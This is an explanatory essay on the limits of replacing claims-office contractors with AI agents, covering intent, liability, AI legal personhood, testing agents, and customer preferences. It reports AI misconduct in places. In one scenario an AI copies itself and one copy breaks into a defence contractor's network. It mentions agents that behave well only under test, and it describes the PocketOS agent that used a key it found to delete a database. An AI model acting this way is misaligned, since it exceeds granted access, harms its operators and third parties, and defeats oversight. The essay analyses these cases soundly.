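2. If a delay existed only because agents lacked one of those abilities, the contractors would remove it.
3. The contractors would still have to wait for local facts, checks, someone to cover losses, and plaster.
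4. Therefore, those delays do not exist only because agents lack an ability that competent people share.

This result is useful because people often assume that whatever AI can't finish must need some special human quality. But it doesn't show that the delays are equally long for agents and contractors, or that they are permanent. A contractor learns the office's habits within months, and an agent that never learned them would eventually face a limit that people don't.

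The experiment also leaves the rest of the office unchanged. If an agent learned everything the specialist knows, its copies could answer all one million questions at once. Her queue exists because a person now answers those questions, and better AI might remove it. But a homeowner who has not decided whether to sell her house would delay her claim no matter who worked in the office.

The first premise covers abilities, but people also have a legal standing that software lacks. They can own houses, hold licences and go to prison. The best objections to the claim are about legal standing as well as ability.

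### Who can say what people want

Catalini and colleagues describe the future firm as a sandwich in which people set the intent, machines do the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. In their view, people will still have to settle conflicts between values that no formal goal captures. For example, a fraud check might stop 20 dishonest claims but delay 500 honest ones. More computing cannot determine whether that is a good trade until someone decides how much the delays matter.

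A contractor hired this morning cannot make that decision for the insurer either. But he might be better than an AI agent at guessing what customers want, because he has had a leaking roof himself.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether people have this kind of advantage. They had 296 people design small computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Each designer started with a plain game, such as a version of Pong, and had three rounds to improve it, playing the current version before each round. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent and could not play the game or revise it.

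The same participants then acted as customers and named the most they would pay, in real money, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for other participants' games. Another 180 people with creative jobs, including 51 from the video game industry, also did worse than the AI when a separate group of customers judged their games.

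In the first study, the designers were also the customers, so they had an unusually good chance to use their own tastes as a guide. The amateurs predicted that customers would pay 9 cents less for the AI's games than for their own, and the professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

The experiment shows that AI can sometimes be better than people at predicting what people in general will like. It is weaker evidence that AI can predict what one person wants in an unusual situation, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far the result applies to markets such as music, books or scientific research.

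Predicting a decision also doesn't give an agent the right to make it. An agent might correctly predict that a homeowner will sell, but the insurer still needs her to choose. Prediction can reduce how many such choices people have to make. If an agent could predict a manager's decisions in 95% of cases, and could tell which cases those were, she would have to make only 500 of every 10,000 decisions. Intent therefore remains partly human, but it comes from the customer or the owner, so hiring more human workers would not supply it.

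### Punishing a person or a machine

A contractor who approves false claims for a friend can lose his job, his licence or his freedom. He may also be ashamed. A model has no savings or career to lose, so the threat of punishment seems to be one reason to trust people that does not apply to AI.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that making only companies liable for harm done by their AI agents will not prevent enough of it, because companies will often know little about what their agents are going to do. They compare this to a law that could punish only Walmart if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Walmart can't watch every employee all the time, while the employee knows his own plans and can easily stop himself.

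Punishment serves several purposes, and not all of them require a human worker. Companies already compensate victims, and the risk of having to pay gives them a reason to prevent harm. An insurer can also run an AI agent through thousands of test claims, record its every action and withdraw all its copies at once, which it can't do with an employee. These methods would fail if the agent behaved well only during tests, but a dishonest employee can do that too.

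Money does not satisfy everyone. The family of a patient who died may want a person to explain what happened and accept blame. A company could name a manager to answer for its AI agents, and she could answer for a million decisions without making each one. This would be fair only if she had the power to test the agents and stop them.

### The dispute over legal personhood

Another proposal is to make AI systems legally responsible for their actions. Pope Leo XIV argued against this in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an October 30 address to AI scientists and other experts. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that they have no body or experience and do not know joy or pain. He argued that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations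 in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that it risked "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity".

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the opposite view. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he argues that AI systems would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue people. His more recent paper with Arbel and Goldstein proposes the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and people own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise its actions only if they carried a secure digital certificate, so a victim could trace them to the A-corp and its human owners.

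The certificate addresses a problem that human contractors rarely pose. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or who was in charge of it. Punishing one copy would do no good if another had done the harm.

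An A-corp is supposed to give the agents themselves a reason to obey the law. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If they lose these when their A-corp breaks the law, capable agents should avoid breaking it and keep out other agents that might. This argument doesn't require agents to be conscious, but it assumes they have fairly stable goals and care about losing resources, which may not be true of an agent that exists for ten minutes to process one claim.

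People can already sue some things that aren't human. Companies are legal persons, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that authorities can arrest a ship and a court can hear a case against it, which helps when the owner is far away. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says there is little doubt that a state could make AI a legal person too.

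It is harder to say whether AIs should be given legal personhood. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* warns that it could shield large companies from liability, much as a foreign subsidiary can. Suppose an insurer divided its agents among a thousand A-corps with $1,000 each. If an agent wrongly refused a homeowner's $6,200 roof claim, she could win her case and collect only $1,000, unless the insurer was also liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that if two AI systems merged, it would be unclear whose legal obligations survived.

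The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because A-corps must have identifiable human owners. However, Arbel and colleagues would hold those owners responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. In other cases the victim would depend on the A-corp's own money. The Pope's worry would then still apply unless the law also required enough capital or insurance. An ordinary insurer doesn't need to be an A-corp to automate its claims handling, since customers can already sue it. Legal personhood would matter more for agents whose owners nobody can find.

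### Knowing how someone fails

Managers have a lifetime of experience with how people fail. They know that tired people skip lines, and that someone who can explain a difficult policy can probably add up an invoice. A manager can therefore learn a good deal about a new contractor from a short interview. She can learn less about an AI agent this way, because it may do something very difficult and then fail at something easy.

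People have this advantage because managers are familiar with them, but managers can become familiar with agents too. An insurer that has checked 600 of an agent's claims has learned something about every copy of that agent, whereas it would learn little about other contractors by checking 600 claims from one.

But agents change faster than people. If a new model arrives every three months and the insurer repeats the 600 checks each time, at $50 each, it spends $120,000 a year, which a large office can easily afford. If a single error could cost $10 million, however, the insurer would need 600,000 clean claims. Collecting them at 1,000 a day would take 600 days, and the insurer would have replaced the model six times by then. The insurer could instead keep each model for longer, or test each new one on old claims whose correct answers it already knows.

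Public distrust of AI also seems to depend mostly on performance. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley in which 2,357 American adults rated a sample of 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI did the job better and at lower cost. People may react differently to real automation than to a description of it, but many appear willing to change their minds.

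### When customers want a person

Some of the remaining opposition is moral. Search Engine Journal reports that about 12% of the occupations in Friis and Riley's survey, including clergy and childcare workers, met strong moral resistance however good the AI was. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also lists fraud examiners among the jobs where increasingly capable AI meets moral objections, so claims offices face some of these objections too.

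The contractor experiment can't explain away this preference for human workers, because contractors would satisfy it and AI agents would not. The preference needs separate treatment from the four limits, which apply to work where the buyer doesn't care who does it. Its importance depends on how much customers will pay for human work.

In the games market, customers would not pay extra for a game because a person had designed it. Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers who had designed each game and did not tell others. Across the studies, customers who didn't know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's. Those who knew offered 6.0 cents more, and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. In the third study, telling customers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. The customers without labels could not tell the games apart,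 so they had not worked out who designed each one.

In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, people chose between hypothetical consultations, and their choices implied that they valued one with AI alone at $67 to $158 less than one with a human clinician. They were more averse to AI when the medical risk was higher. The dollar figures may be too high because people were not spending their own money. But the group most averse to AI also knew the most about it, which suggests that the preference will not disappear just because people learn how AI works.

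Customers sometimes prefer the machine. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied 241,517 real choices at delivery stations run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers were about 11% more likely to choose a robot when a package was private, but they preferred human couriers in bad weather. A homeowner with an embarrassing claim might likewise prefer an AI agent.

### Trading one limit for another

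A company can often use one resource to ease a shortage of another. For example, insurance can replace some checking. The earlier $50 check catches 80% of $10,000 errors. Suppose an insurer charges 30% more than the average loss it expects to cover.

| Error rate | Cost per claim with insurance only | Cost per claim with a check, and insurance for what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $130 | $76 |
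| 0.1% | $13 | $52.60 |

At the higher error rate, the company should check every claim and insure against the errors it misses. At the lower rate, insurance alone costs about a quarter as much.

But insurance can't replace all checking. Catalini and colleagues point out that nobody can profitably take on a risk without a cheap way to verify the agent's work. Someone has to estimate the agent's error rate before the insurer can set a price. Checking a sample is enough for this, and it takes much less work than checking everything. For a company that handles a million claims, 600 sample checks at $50 each add only three cents per claim. A company that used to leave the losses to its customers will check more once it is liable for them, while insurance reduces checking in a company that was doing too much.

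Better records can also replace checking. Suppose 0.8% of claims contain an error, and 30% of those errors happen because a fact is missing from the file. Checking costs $50 per claim, and the errors it misses cost an average of $16 per claim, for a total of $66. If the office spends $5 per claim on recording the missing facts, the error rate falls to 0.56%, and the $50 check is no longer worthwhile. The total is then $61 per claim, made up of $5 for recording and $56 for errors. This saves only $5 per claim, but it also eliminates the review queue.

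Physical work can be a form of checking. Spraying a repaired roof with a hose for an hour may reveal a leak that would otherwise appear in the next storm. A drug trial takes so long partly because researchers have to watch patients for a year to learn what the drug does to them in that time. Cutting the trial to six months would save time, but it would miss any harm that takes nine months to develop, and doctors would have to discover it later. Similarly, builders who test concrete after seven days instead of 28 save time but have to estimate its final strength.

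Easing one limit can also make another worse. AI has sped up scientists' desk work while many of their backlogs of untested ideas have grown. PocketOS, the car rental software company, had the same problem with context and liability. An agent that can read more files needs to ask people fewer questions, but it can also find things it should not use, like the key that PocketOS's agent used to delete the main database. Read-only file access would not have prevented the deletion, because reading the key was enough. The company would have had to keep the key where the agent could not look, or use one that could not delete anything.
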